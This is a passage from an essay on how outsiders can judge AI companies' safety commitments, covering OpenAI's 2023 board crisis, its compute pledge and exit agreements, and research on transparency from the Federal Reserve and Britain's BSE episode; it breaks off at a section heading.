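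Nolan reported that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

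If Amodei's account is accurate, this counts for more than a statement that staff discuss safety, because the company gave up time it could have used. But to check the account, outsiders would need to know when training was originally due to start, and Anthropic hadn't published a schedule. A company whose data centre was running six weeks late could make the same announcement. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic with employee-like access may be able to rule this out.

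The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The announcement may not have caused the rise, since there were also rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, if investors reward a company for announcing a delay, even a careless company has a reason to announce one, so outsiders should be less impressed when a company does.

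In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but added that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This commitment depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 promise depended on capability thresholds and safeguards that people could at least try to assess.

Many specialists had made up their minds before the essay came out. On November 18, the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement criticizing the risks Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people have now signed it, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in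 AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who still considers the company's best practices "woefully inadequate", accepted that it sometimes gives something up to do the right thing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

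## OpenAI, 2023 to 2024: a board that gave no reasons and staff who could not speak

Anthropic's employees could tell their friends that the company would pause but could not make it do so, whereas OpenAI's directors had power over their company in 2023. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sells ChatGPT and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it would help OpenAI resist pressure from investors, Piedmont Exedra reported.

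In November 2023, after weeks of private discussion, the directors fired Altman. Five days later he was back and most of them were leaving the board. Their discussion ended in a binding vote, so it was not informal safety deliberation. But the decision could last only if employees and investors accepted it, and the directors had not explained their reasons to them.

### The firing and the reversal

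Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman on Friday, November 17. They were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who lost his board seat the same day. The directors said publicly that after "a deliberative review process" they had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in a law review article by Fan and Nguyen). They gave no examples or evidence. A day later, Fortune (2023) reported that the cause of the firing was still unclear.

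The directors told only their lawyers before they fired Altman. Toner later explained that they expected him to undermine them if he found out, according to Gizmodo. That was a good reason for secrecy before the vote, but they stayed almost as quiet after it. They asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to run the company temporarily but didn't tell her why they had fired Altman, although much of their evidence had come from her. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal established this in a 2025 account, which Mowshowitz summarized in *OpenAI #12*.

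McCauley testified that she heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". If the reports were right, employees had heard the two men's explanation but had not been given one by the board. More than 90% of the staff threatened to quit, as OODA Loop noted, and on November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman.

Employees had reasons to want Altman back besides confidence in his honesty, so the 90 percent figure doesn't show that they trusted him. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that their shares would be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI carried on as a fast-growing startup. Even Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return, though before the firing he had written a memo for the other directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026),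 in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Sutskever testified that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. An outsider counting signatures couldn't have distinguished his from that of someone who trusted Altman.

### What the directors had been discussing

Toner gave her reasons on a podcast in May 2024, six months after the board fired Altman and too late to affect the outcome. She said the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In the end, she said, "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us."

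The dispute escalated over *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET paper on trust and costly signals that Toner co-wrote. The paper presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. Toner told the podcast that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her out (Fortune, 2024). Hagey gives a more specific account, in which Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, though McCauley had said no such thing. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper, and that he had at one point supported removing Toner.

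Several complaints concerned a joint safety board that was supposed to review models before release. Altman told the directors that it had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. He also let Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, test GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval and didn't tell the directors. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a later model to skip the review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

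Murati gave that testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who helped found the company and now owns a competitor. Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Murati also described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". McCauley said the board had heard that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty. Altman disputed this and told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

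After two hours, the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits, according to Fortune (2026). Musk promised to appeal, PBS reported. His lawyers had a strong incentive to select the most damaging evidence against Altman.

Some of what came out was unflattering to the board. Sutskever's memo ran to 52 pages, and by his own account most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He said he hadn't checked her stories with the other people named in them because "it didn't occur to me". He admitted he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in one of the complaints, had gone through safety review. He thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. He also remembered a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. The directors were unlikely to want to publicize that call while they were trying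 to win over OpenAI's employees.

Publishing the evidence in November 2023 might therefore not have saved the board, because staff would have noticed how much of it was second-hand. But they could also have asked Murati, who worked with them and has since confirmed some of it under oath. Sutskever said the episode taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", which the directors gave nobody outside their small group a chance to get.

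### A review in summary

In December 2023, a special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct an outside inquiry. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarizing the inquiry and declared full confidence in Altman, who rejoined the board.

O'Brien and Hadero reported at the time that OpenAI did not release the full report. But according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found in April 2026 that the inquiry had never produced a written report.

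According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board's statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This means the directors did fire Altman because they thought he wasn't candid with them, but it doesn't establish whether they were right. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether removing him was reasonable. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

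The best-known finding is that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The directors complained that they couldn't believe what Altman told them, some of which was about safety reviews, and both accounts can be true. Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, also rejects the popular story that people worried about AI catastrophe staged the firing. But directors who can't rely on what the chief executive says about safety reviews will struggle to oversee safety, whatever they think of the current product.

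WilmerHale doesn't meet the definition of an independent intermediary, because OpenAI paid it and decided what to publish. The committee had some independence, since neither of its two members had been on the board during the dispute and the old directors had agreed to their appointment. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the two men but was too far removed to judge the investigation. WilmerHale had at least interviewed him, so outsiders were even less able to judge it.

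When Toner and McCauley described their experience in the Economist in May 2024, Taylor and Summers rejected their claims and cited the review. Neither pair of directors had published its evidence, so readers had to decide which pair to believe. Some policymakers seem to have found the former directors worth hearing. Time (2024) reported that more senior officials sought Toner's advice in 2024 than in any previous year, and her published advice was that "without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable". The public had probably paid less attention. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that before the 2026 trial, fewer people in the San Francisco Bay Area jury pool knew of Altman than of Musk, even if they had heard of ChatGPT.

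### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the firing, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which sounded easy to check. Compute means processing power, mostly on the specialized chips that AI companies compete to buy, so the promise looked like a real sacrifice.

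In May 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never got close to 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that it received far less through the normal quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. The team published one notable paper, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

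One source pointed out that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and so owed the team 20. If it meant to provide them evenly over four years, it owed 5 units a year, or about 4 by the middle of May 2024. If it meant to provide 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last, it owed less than 1 unit by then. Tech Brew reports the New Yorker's finding that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the same total, OpenAI was well behind the first schedule and ahead of the second.

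The refused requests are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the low total, because a company that planned to provide most of the compute later could still have met small requests early. Five sources said the problem got worse after the November crisis, when Sutskever stopped coming to work and the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

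On May 17, 2024, days after Sutskever's departure became public, Leike explained on X why he had resigned too. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time before reaching "a breaking point", according to OODA Loop. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. More safety researchers left over the summer.

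Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said they wanted rigorous testing of the models under development, with less emphasis on theoretical work about future ones. This is a defensible research strategy, and a company may reasonably change how it allocates its chips. But OpenAI could have announced that it was withdrawing the pledge, as Anthropic later did with its promise to pause. Instead, outsiders learned what had happened from a resignation and anonymous sources.

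In CSET's terms, OpenAI had tied its hands, but only its own staff could see whether it kept its commitment. Outsiders could have verified a promise of a stated number of chip-hours each quarter if Leike had publicly confirmed that they arrived. Leike did eventually speak publicly, but Kahn's sources wouldn't give their names because they feared losing their jobs or the shares they had already earned.

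### What departing staff had to sign

Their fear about the shares was well founded. Kahn reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a separation agreement with a strict non-disparagement clause. If they criticized the company in public, or even acknowledged that the clause existed, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, meaning shares they already owned. The company told them they would also lose the equity if they refused to sign.

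The news site Vox revealed these terms in May 2024, the week of the Superalignment resignations. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision that let OpenAI take back equity and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never used it, was rewriting its exit paperwork, and would fix the agreement of any former employee who asked. Later that month the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms except where they bound both sides.

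Altman may well have been telling the truth when he said he did not know about a rule that discouraged criticism of his company. If so, that also raises doubts about oversight. Whether or not he knew, the company corrected the rule only after a journalist obtained the terms.

In June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Only seven of the 13 gave their names, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, they wrote, and many of the risks that worried them weren't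 yet regulated. They asked AI companies to agree to four things:

- to make or enforce no agreement that bans criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money people have already earned;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
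- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It had also set up an anonymous hotline for employees after the WilmerHale review. A hotline may help directors learn what managers would prefer to hide, but it gives people outside the company no information.

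Platformer found the public charges thin. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signers' agreements might explain the lack of detail, and expected readers to interpret the letter according to their existing beliefs about AI risk. Hagey's account of the test in India, published the following year, appears to describe the same episode. The complaint now looks much stronger than it did in June 2024, but readers could not have known that then.

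### What confidentiality can excuse

OpenAI's directors and managers had some good reasons for secrecy. A board that publicly calls its chief executive a liar risks a lawsuit. Executives will stop confiding in directors if their complaints end up in the newspapers. Murati had particular cause for caution. According to Hagey, when Murati criticized Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until she promised not to take her feedback to the board. AI companies also have technical secrets to keep from competitors.

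In November 2023 these reasons justified withholding Murati's name and her screenshots. They didn't justify silence about the launch of ChatGPT or the startup fund, because the directors knew first-hand what Altman had failed to tell them and didn't need to cite an informant. Neither example would have revealed a technical secret. A lawyer might still have advised silence, since even a true accusation can lead to an expensive lawsuit, but the directors could at least have briefed Murati in private before asking her to take over.

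The need for frank advice is a good reason to keep the WilmerHale interviews private, but a weaker reason to withhold the conclusions on particular allegations. OpenAI could have published whether the lawyers thought Altman had misreported McCauley's views to Sutskever, even if they could only say that they couldn't establish it. Written findings against Altman would have been useful to anyone suing the company. That is a sensible reason for a company's lawyers to avoid them, but it doesn't reassure the public.

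Confidentiality is an even weaker reason for not reporting progress on the compute pledge. OpenAI had reason to hide how many chips it owned, since competitors could use the figure, but publishing the fraction of the promised 20% that it had delivered would have revealed very little.

The exit agreements are the hardest to defend. An ordinary confidentiality agreement already protects trade secrets. A non-disparagement clause also covers opinions, including accurate ones that reveal no secrets. Companies sometimes pay departing staff extra to avoid a public quarrel, but OpenAI threatened to take back what people had already earned. The agreements also banned staff from mentioning the clause, and it is hard to think of a legitimate secret that this ban would protect.

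### What an ex-employee's silence is worth

Outsiders can normally learn something when people leave a company and don't complain. Take again the outsider who thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab is careful, and suppose that a safety researcher leaves. With no penalty for speaking, suppose 90% of those who leave careful labs say nothing critical in public, compared with 40% of those who leave careless ones. The researcher says nothing. The chance that the lab is careful rises to

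(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 49%.

Now suppose anyone who speaks may lose most of their savings, so that 99% stay quiet at careful labs and 95% at careless ones. The same silence raises the estimate only to

(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.297 / 0.962 ≈ 31%.

If three researchers leave independently and all stay silent, the estimate is 83% without the penalty and 33% with it. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The closer the penalty comes to silencing everyone, the less anyone can infer from silence, however many people leave.

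A secret penalty is worse, because outsiders don't know to adjust for it. Before May 2024, somebody who noticed that OpenAI's former staff rarely criticized it might have moved to 49% or 83% when the evidence justified 31% or 33%. After learning about the agreements, that person would have had to discount years of silence, including the silence of people who really were content.

The clause would have hurt OpenAI even if it had been a careful company with happy staff, because it made their good opinion worthless as evidence. Altman's assurance that the company never took back anyone's equity doesn't fix this, since a company doesn't have to carry out a threat if people are frightened enough to keep quiet.

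## Experiments on opening closed decisions to the public

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, they withheld both the record of their discussions and their reasons. Political scientists have found that publishing discussions, an obvious thing to demand of AI companies, is an unreliable way to win public trust, though almost all their tests involved governments. Explaining a decision afterwards usually works at least as well. Publication can also change the discussions, as researchers found when the US central bank began releasing transcripts of its meetings.

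### Reasons and records

In a vignette experiment, each participant reads one version of a short invented story and then answers questions about it. The researchers assign the versions at random, so they can attribute differences in the answers to differences between the versions. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) used this method with stories about a school adopting new rules of conduct. Some participants read the reasons for the rules, while others read about the deliberations.

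A careful explanation of the reasoning behind a decision, given after a closed meeting, made people considerably more willing to accept how the school had made it. Full openness raised acceptance more than this only when the discussion came close to a democratic ideal, with respectful and rational argument.

Few real discussions are orderly, least of all on an internal chat channel, where people joke, exaggerate and wander off the subject. A lab might therefore lose trust by publishing a messy argument, even if it led to a good decision. If the lab tidied up the argument first, outsiders would be judging an edited version of it.

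Explanations also have a weakness, since the participants had no way to check them. An explanation that includes nothing outsiders can verify is easy to give whether or not it is true, and the experiment suggests that people find such explanations fairly persuasive when they are well written.

In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues extended the comparison to three real Dutch regulators, which oversee financial markets, health care and schools. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,546 adults, each of whom read about one regulator. A control group got only general information about it, and a second group also learned of a decision about whether to punish a rule-breaker or show leniency. Three more groups got further detail about how the regulator had decided, why, or both.

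Information about the decision increased trust in the schools and health care regulators but not in the financial regulator. Reasons increased trust more than other kinds of information did, but only for the schools regulator. The study may have missed smaller benefits because it had 15 groups of about 100 people each, one for each combination of three regulators and five versions. A difference of less than about a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups of that size is hard to tell from chance.

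The effects of openness also varied by policy area in an experiment with over 1,000 participants, described by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014). *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (de Fine Licht, 2014) reports that openness was less effective for decisions that involve trade-offs over human life and death or well-being. This is a problem for AI labs, because an honest explanation of why a company released a powerful model might have to state what risk of mass death the company accepted and what it expected in return. Many people would find that repellent even if the decision was defensible.

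### Readers of council minutes

In *Transparency of public decision-making*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2010) tested openness using council minutes, a kind of record that Dutch local councils put online. One group of participants saw no information about a council's minutes, one saw a restricted amount, and one saw the full minutes.

Participants who saw more of the minutes rated the council as significantly less competent than those who saw none. Those who saw the restricted version thought the council was less honest. Grimmelikhuijsen's explanation for the lower competence ratings is that people expect politicians to make decisions rationally, and the minutes showed them how chaotic the process is.

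A council may look incompetent if it publishes everything, and may look as though it is hiding something if it publishes only selected parts. AI companies nearly always face the second problem because they have to redact trade secrets and security details. Even a fair redaction may make them seem less honest.

The lower rating for competence isn't necessarily bad, however. If people had an unrealistic idea of how councils work, those who read the minutes learned something true. Well-informed participants also based their judgment of competence more on what they knew about the process and less on how credible the council's website seemed. O'Neill holds that trust should go to those who deserve it, and by that standard an experiment can lower trust and still leave people better off. Grimmelikhuijsen measured opinions of the council, so the results don't show whether the new opinions were more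 accurate.

### The average effect

Studies of transparency and trust in government have had mixed results. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), a meta-analysis, combines 436 estimates from 49 of these studies. The average effect was positive and statistically significant, at 0.13.

An effect of 0.13 is small on either of the usual scales. If it is a difference in standard deviations, a typical person who saw more information would trust the government more than about 55% of those who saw less do. If it is a correlation, transparency would account for less than 2% of the variation in trust.

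The effect was weaker when people got the information through a computer and when the information was about how a government made decisions. A lab that put its internal debates on a website would combine both conditions. The effect also varied with the amount of information and with its "color", the field's term for how favorable it looks. Neither relationship was linear, so doubling the amount of disclosure would not necessarily double the gain.

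*25 Years of Transparency Research* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and Cucciniello, 2017) reviewed 187 studies from 1990 to 2015 and concluded that government transparency is effective at increasing participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption, but less effective at producing trust and legitimacy. An official who expects the public to read the accounts has a reason to keep them honest, even if the public doesn't trust the official more as a result. If the same is true of AI labs, disclosure could make them more trustworthy without increasing public trust much, and that would still be a good reason to require it.

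### The right to look, and the effect of secrecy

*Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020) tested whether people trust government agencies more when they know that somebody could read the records, even if they don't want to do so themselves. In two survey experiments with American adults, the researchers told some participants about open government data or about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies. They expected this to raise trust, but awareness of the act tended to make no difference or to lower trust slightly.

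Secrecy did have a clear effect in Germany, where Juhl and Hilpert (2019) ran an experiment within a representative survey panel for *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*. They wanted to explain why a trade agreement between the European Union and the United States drew huge protests in 2015 and 2016, when its consequences for most people were either unclear or favorable. Even elected representatives could read many of the documents only in a secure room in Brussels.

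Juhl and Hilpert described hypothetical international agreements that differed in how openly the parties had negotiated them. An agreement negotiated in secret was almost 16 percent less likely to win approval than an otherwise identical one negotiated in the open, and secrecy reduced approval of both environmental and trade agreements. Juhl and Hilpert doubt that ordinary citizens would read thousands of pages of legal text, but argue that openness reassures people because members of parliament and journalists can raise the alarm while there is still time to change the agreement.

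The American and German results are compatible. The American researchers reminded people of a general right that had existed for decades, and the reminder may have suggested that agencies have things to hide. The German participants learned how a particular agreement was negotiated. A lab may gain very little from announcing that it is generally open to scrutiny, and people may judge whatever it produces more harshly if it is known for secrecy.

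### Admitting bad news

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when an authority discloses facts that count against its own advice. Their experiments included more than 13,000 people in representative samples of Americans and Danes. Some participants read a vague, reassuring message about a vaccine, while others read one that openly described the vaccine's features, either good or bad.

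Disclosing a vaccine's bad features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. A vague, reassuring message didn't make people more willing either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. British ministers took the reassuring approach to BSE, a fatal cattle disease, in the 1990s.

Costly signaling is an obvious explanation for the result. A health authority that cared only about the number of vaccinations would leave out the side effects, so admitting them is evidence that it cares about something else. An AI company can benefit in the same way from publishing a test result, but only if the result really is embarrassing, because a company that describes its model as frighteningly powerful may be advertising it.

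Petersen's experiments also complicate the argument that AI companies should stop talking about danger, as airlines did. Bad news can put people off a product while improving their opinion of whoever told them. A sales department could therefore conclude that a disclosure had failed, while a safety department looking at the same survey concluded that it had worked.

### From governments to AI companies

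These experiments are a rough guide to AI labs at best. Most participants were judging governments, which don't sell shares and can be voted out. People may suspect a company's motives more and read its explanations less generously. The stakes are also lower for a school's rules of conduct than for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The vaccine experiments come closest on stakes, but unlike AI labs, the health authorities weren't selling the product.

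Nearly all the participants gave their opinions in one sitting, minutes after reading something. This leaves out the main way people come to trust an institution, which is by comparing what it said with what happened later. Ten years of explanations that turned out to be accurate may build much more trust than a single explanation. A small gain from one explanation could also fade by the following week.

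The participants were also members of the public, and they mostly read what the researchers gave them. In ordinary life, they would probably hear about an AI company's records from a journalist who had picked out the worst sentence. Specialists in AI safety might learn much more from the records. For example, they could check whether an objection raised in March was still unanswered when the model came out in June.

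### The Federal Reserve after 1993

Researchers write the discussion in a vignette, so it doesn't capture how real staff would react to being watched. The best evidence of that reaction comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Its 19 seats belong to seven governors, who work in Washington, and the presidents of the 12 regional reserve banks. Only 12 members vote at any one time, but all of them join in the discussion.

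From the 1970s, Fed staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and the members believed that the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay and later did the same for new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they expected publication.

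Greenspan had told Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this prediction using the meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each one, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and then asked the other members for their views. Meade and Stasavage found that members were less likely to voice disagreement with him after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, they looked at the formal votes, which the Fed had published both before and after 1993. Publishing the transcripts shouldn't have affected those votes, and their statistical model showed no effect.

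The raw counts look less clear-cut. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) used the same data in *Transparency and Pre-meetings* but left out 1993, leaving two periods of 32 meetings each. The counts below cover voting members only.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors who voiced disagreement | 17 | 5 |
| Regional presidents who voiced disagreement | 31 | 22 |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |
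| Dissenting votes by regional presidents | 19 | 11 |

Voiced disagreement fell by 44% overall, and dissenting votes by 63%. Fear of the transcripts can't directly explain the fall in dissenting votes, since votes were already public. Members may have agreed more in the later period, though Swank and colleagues point out that interest rates changed twice as often then and policy was, if anything, harder to set. They suspect members moved some of their arguments to private meetings held beforehand.

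Their mathematical model shows why experts might do this. In one example, a committee has three members, each with a 50% chance of being competent. Competent members always judge the economy correctly, and the others guess. The committee should change the interest rate only if all three privately favor the change. Outsiders who see a change can infer that all three agreed. Because competent people agree with one another more often than guessers do, outsiders raise their estimate of the chance that each member is competent from 50% to 64%. If the rate stays the same, they lower it to 46%.

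Members who care about their reputations are therefore tempted to change the rate when only two of them favor it, then claim they were unanimous. Secrecy makes this easy, so outsiders have some reason to be suspicious of closed meetings. But publishing a transcript may not remove the temptation, because members can settle their differences privately beforehand and appear unanimous on the record.

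Some evidence suggests that this happened. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that Greenspan used to visit the governors one by one before meetings of the full committee. Later Greenspan used the governors' own Monday meeting, which the regional presidents didn't attend and which Meyer described as having "a much truer give-and-take". The governors also remained united in public. According to figures in Calomiris (2020), governors cast 204 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993 but only four in the following twenty years, when regional presidents cast 72.

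AI researchers could avoid a published chat channel even more easily than governors avoid a formal meeting, by walking over to a colleague's desk or using a messaging app on their own phones. Outsiders with a complete record of the official channel might wrongly assume it contained the whole argument.

### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both benefits and harms from publishing what members said. They expected members to prepare more if they knew outsiders would read their words (discipline), but also to be more afraid of standing out (conformity). They used software to count words and sort them into topics, and analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present their views of the economy, usually after weeks of preparation. In the second, they respond to the chairman's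 proposal, so they have to improvise more.

After 1993, the average member used 30% more words in the policy discussion but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The use of numbers rose by 45%. Members seem to have been reading from prepared notes. But other things changed in the 1990s, and the Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short interruptions.

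To get around these problems, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have reputations to make, so publication should affect them more. The quantity of interest is

(change among newcomers) − (change among veterans).

Anything that affected all members equally, such as a recession or a new editing policy, cancels out. A newcomer here has 20 years less experience in the Federal Reserve system than the veteran. Each percentage below is the extra change among newcomers as a share of the earlier average for all members.

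Relative to veterans, newcomers increased their use of numbers in the discussion of the economy by an extra 48% and covered a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, they cut their statements by an extra 34% and their questions by an extra 52%, kept to a narrower range of topics, and used language that predicted less dissent from Greenspan. So newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly and then challenged the chairman less. Almost none of these effects appeared in a test that used October 1990 as a false date for the change, which makes it less likely that newcomers and veterans were already diverging.

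Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the regional presidents, who took no part in the governors' Monday meeting, and the main effects grew stronger. The private meetings therefore don't easily explain these results.

To estimate the net effect, they measured each member's influence by how much other influential members later took up the topics that member had raised. Newcomers' influence on the next meeting rose relative to that of veterans, by 1% to 6% on the committee as a whole and 2% to 12% on Greenspan, depending on how the researchers measured topic similarity. They concluded that the gain from preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity.

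The estimate is ingenious but indirect, because a colleague may take up a topic to explain why it doesn't matter. Hansen and colleagues also note that the result doesn't show that interest-rate policy improved. The two effects might balance differently in a lab's safety discussions, where better statistics wouldn't make up for a junior researcher who noticed a fatal flaw and decided not to mention it.

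Gardner and Woolley (2017) dispute that publication did any lasting harm to the Fed's deliberations. They searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for words and phrases people use to give reasons. These appeared in 14.3% of sentences before the change and 18.6% after it. But the rise had begun around August 1987, when Greenspan became chairman, and once they allowed for leadership and other factors, publication made no significant difference. They also noted that Meade and Stasavage had studied a short period in which disagreement was already rare. By Gardner and Woolley's measure, though, a member who reads out a carefully reasoned script scores as well as one who changes a colleague's mind.

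The Bank of England got some of the benefits of publication with less of the harm. Its interest-rate committee used to meet for two days, with free debate on the first and prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues approved of this because members do their thinking before the second day, and publication gives them a reason to do it well.

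An AI lab could copy the idea by keeping its debates private but having each person with a say in a release write down their position and reasons. It would have to publish these statements much sooner than a central bank does. On the Fed's five-year schedule, a lab would now be releasing records from late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out.

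## BSE in Britain: expert advice in private, reassurance in public

BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease of cattle that British government vets first identified in 1986. It spread through cattle feed made partly from the remains of other cattle.

For years, ministers had to make public statements about BSE while nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. The British public heard reassuring messages until 1996, whereas participants in Petersen's vaccine experiments read only one. Unlike the informal discussion in AI labs, the deliberation behind the British messages involved appointed committees and written advice, but most of it still took place in private.

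### What the experts thought

In the spring of 1988 the government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to assess the danger from BSE. None of them specialized in this family of diseases. The Southwood Working Party met in private and published its conclusions in February 1989. It reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease that British sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any sign that it infected people, and thought it "most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health. But it added that if this was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

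In May 1990 vets confirmed a disease similar to BSE in a pet cat. Cats weren't known to catch scrapie, so this was a reason to doubt the comparison between BSE and scrapie. By then the government had a standing committee that included specialists, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC). SEAC still considered beef safe, but its confidence depended increasingly on a November 1989 law that required slaughterhouses to keep cattle brain, spinal cord and some other offal out of human food. "Beef is safe" had come to mean that beef was safe if slaughterhouses did this properly. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat.

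Outside scientists could do little to check the official view. The epidemiologist Roy Anderson told the later public inquiry that it was a struggle to get parts of the BSE database from the Central Veterinary Laboratory, which belonged to the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food. According to Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'*, the laboratory was still refusing information in 1997, even after SEAC's chairman and the government's chief scientist had pleaded for it. The ministry regarded the size and location of herds as confidential. Epidemiologists need those facts to work out how a disease is spreading, though farmers may have had a fair claim to some privacy.

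### What ministers said

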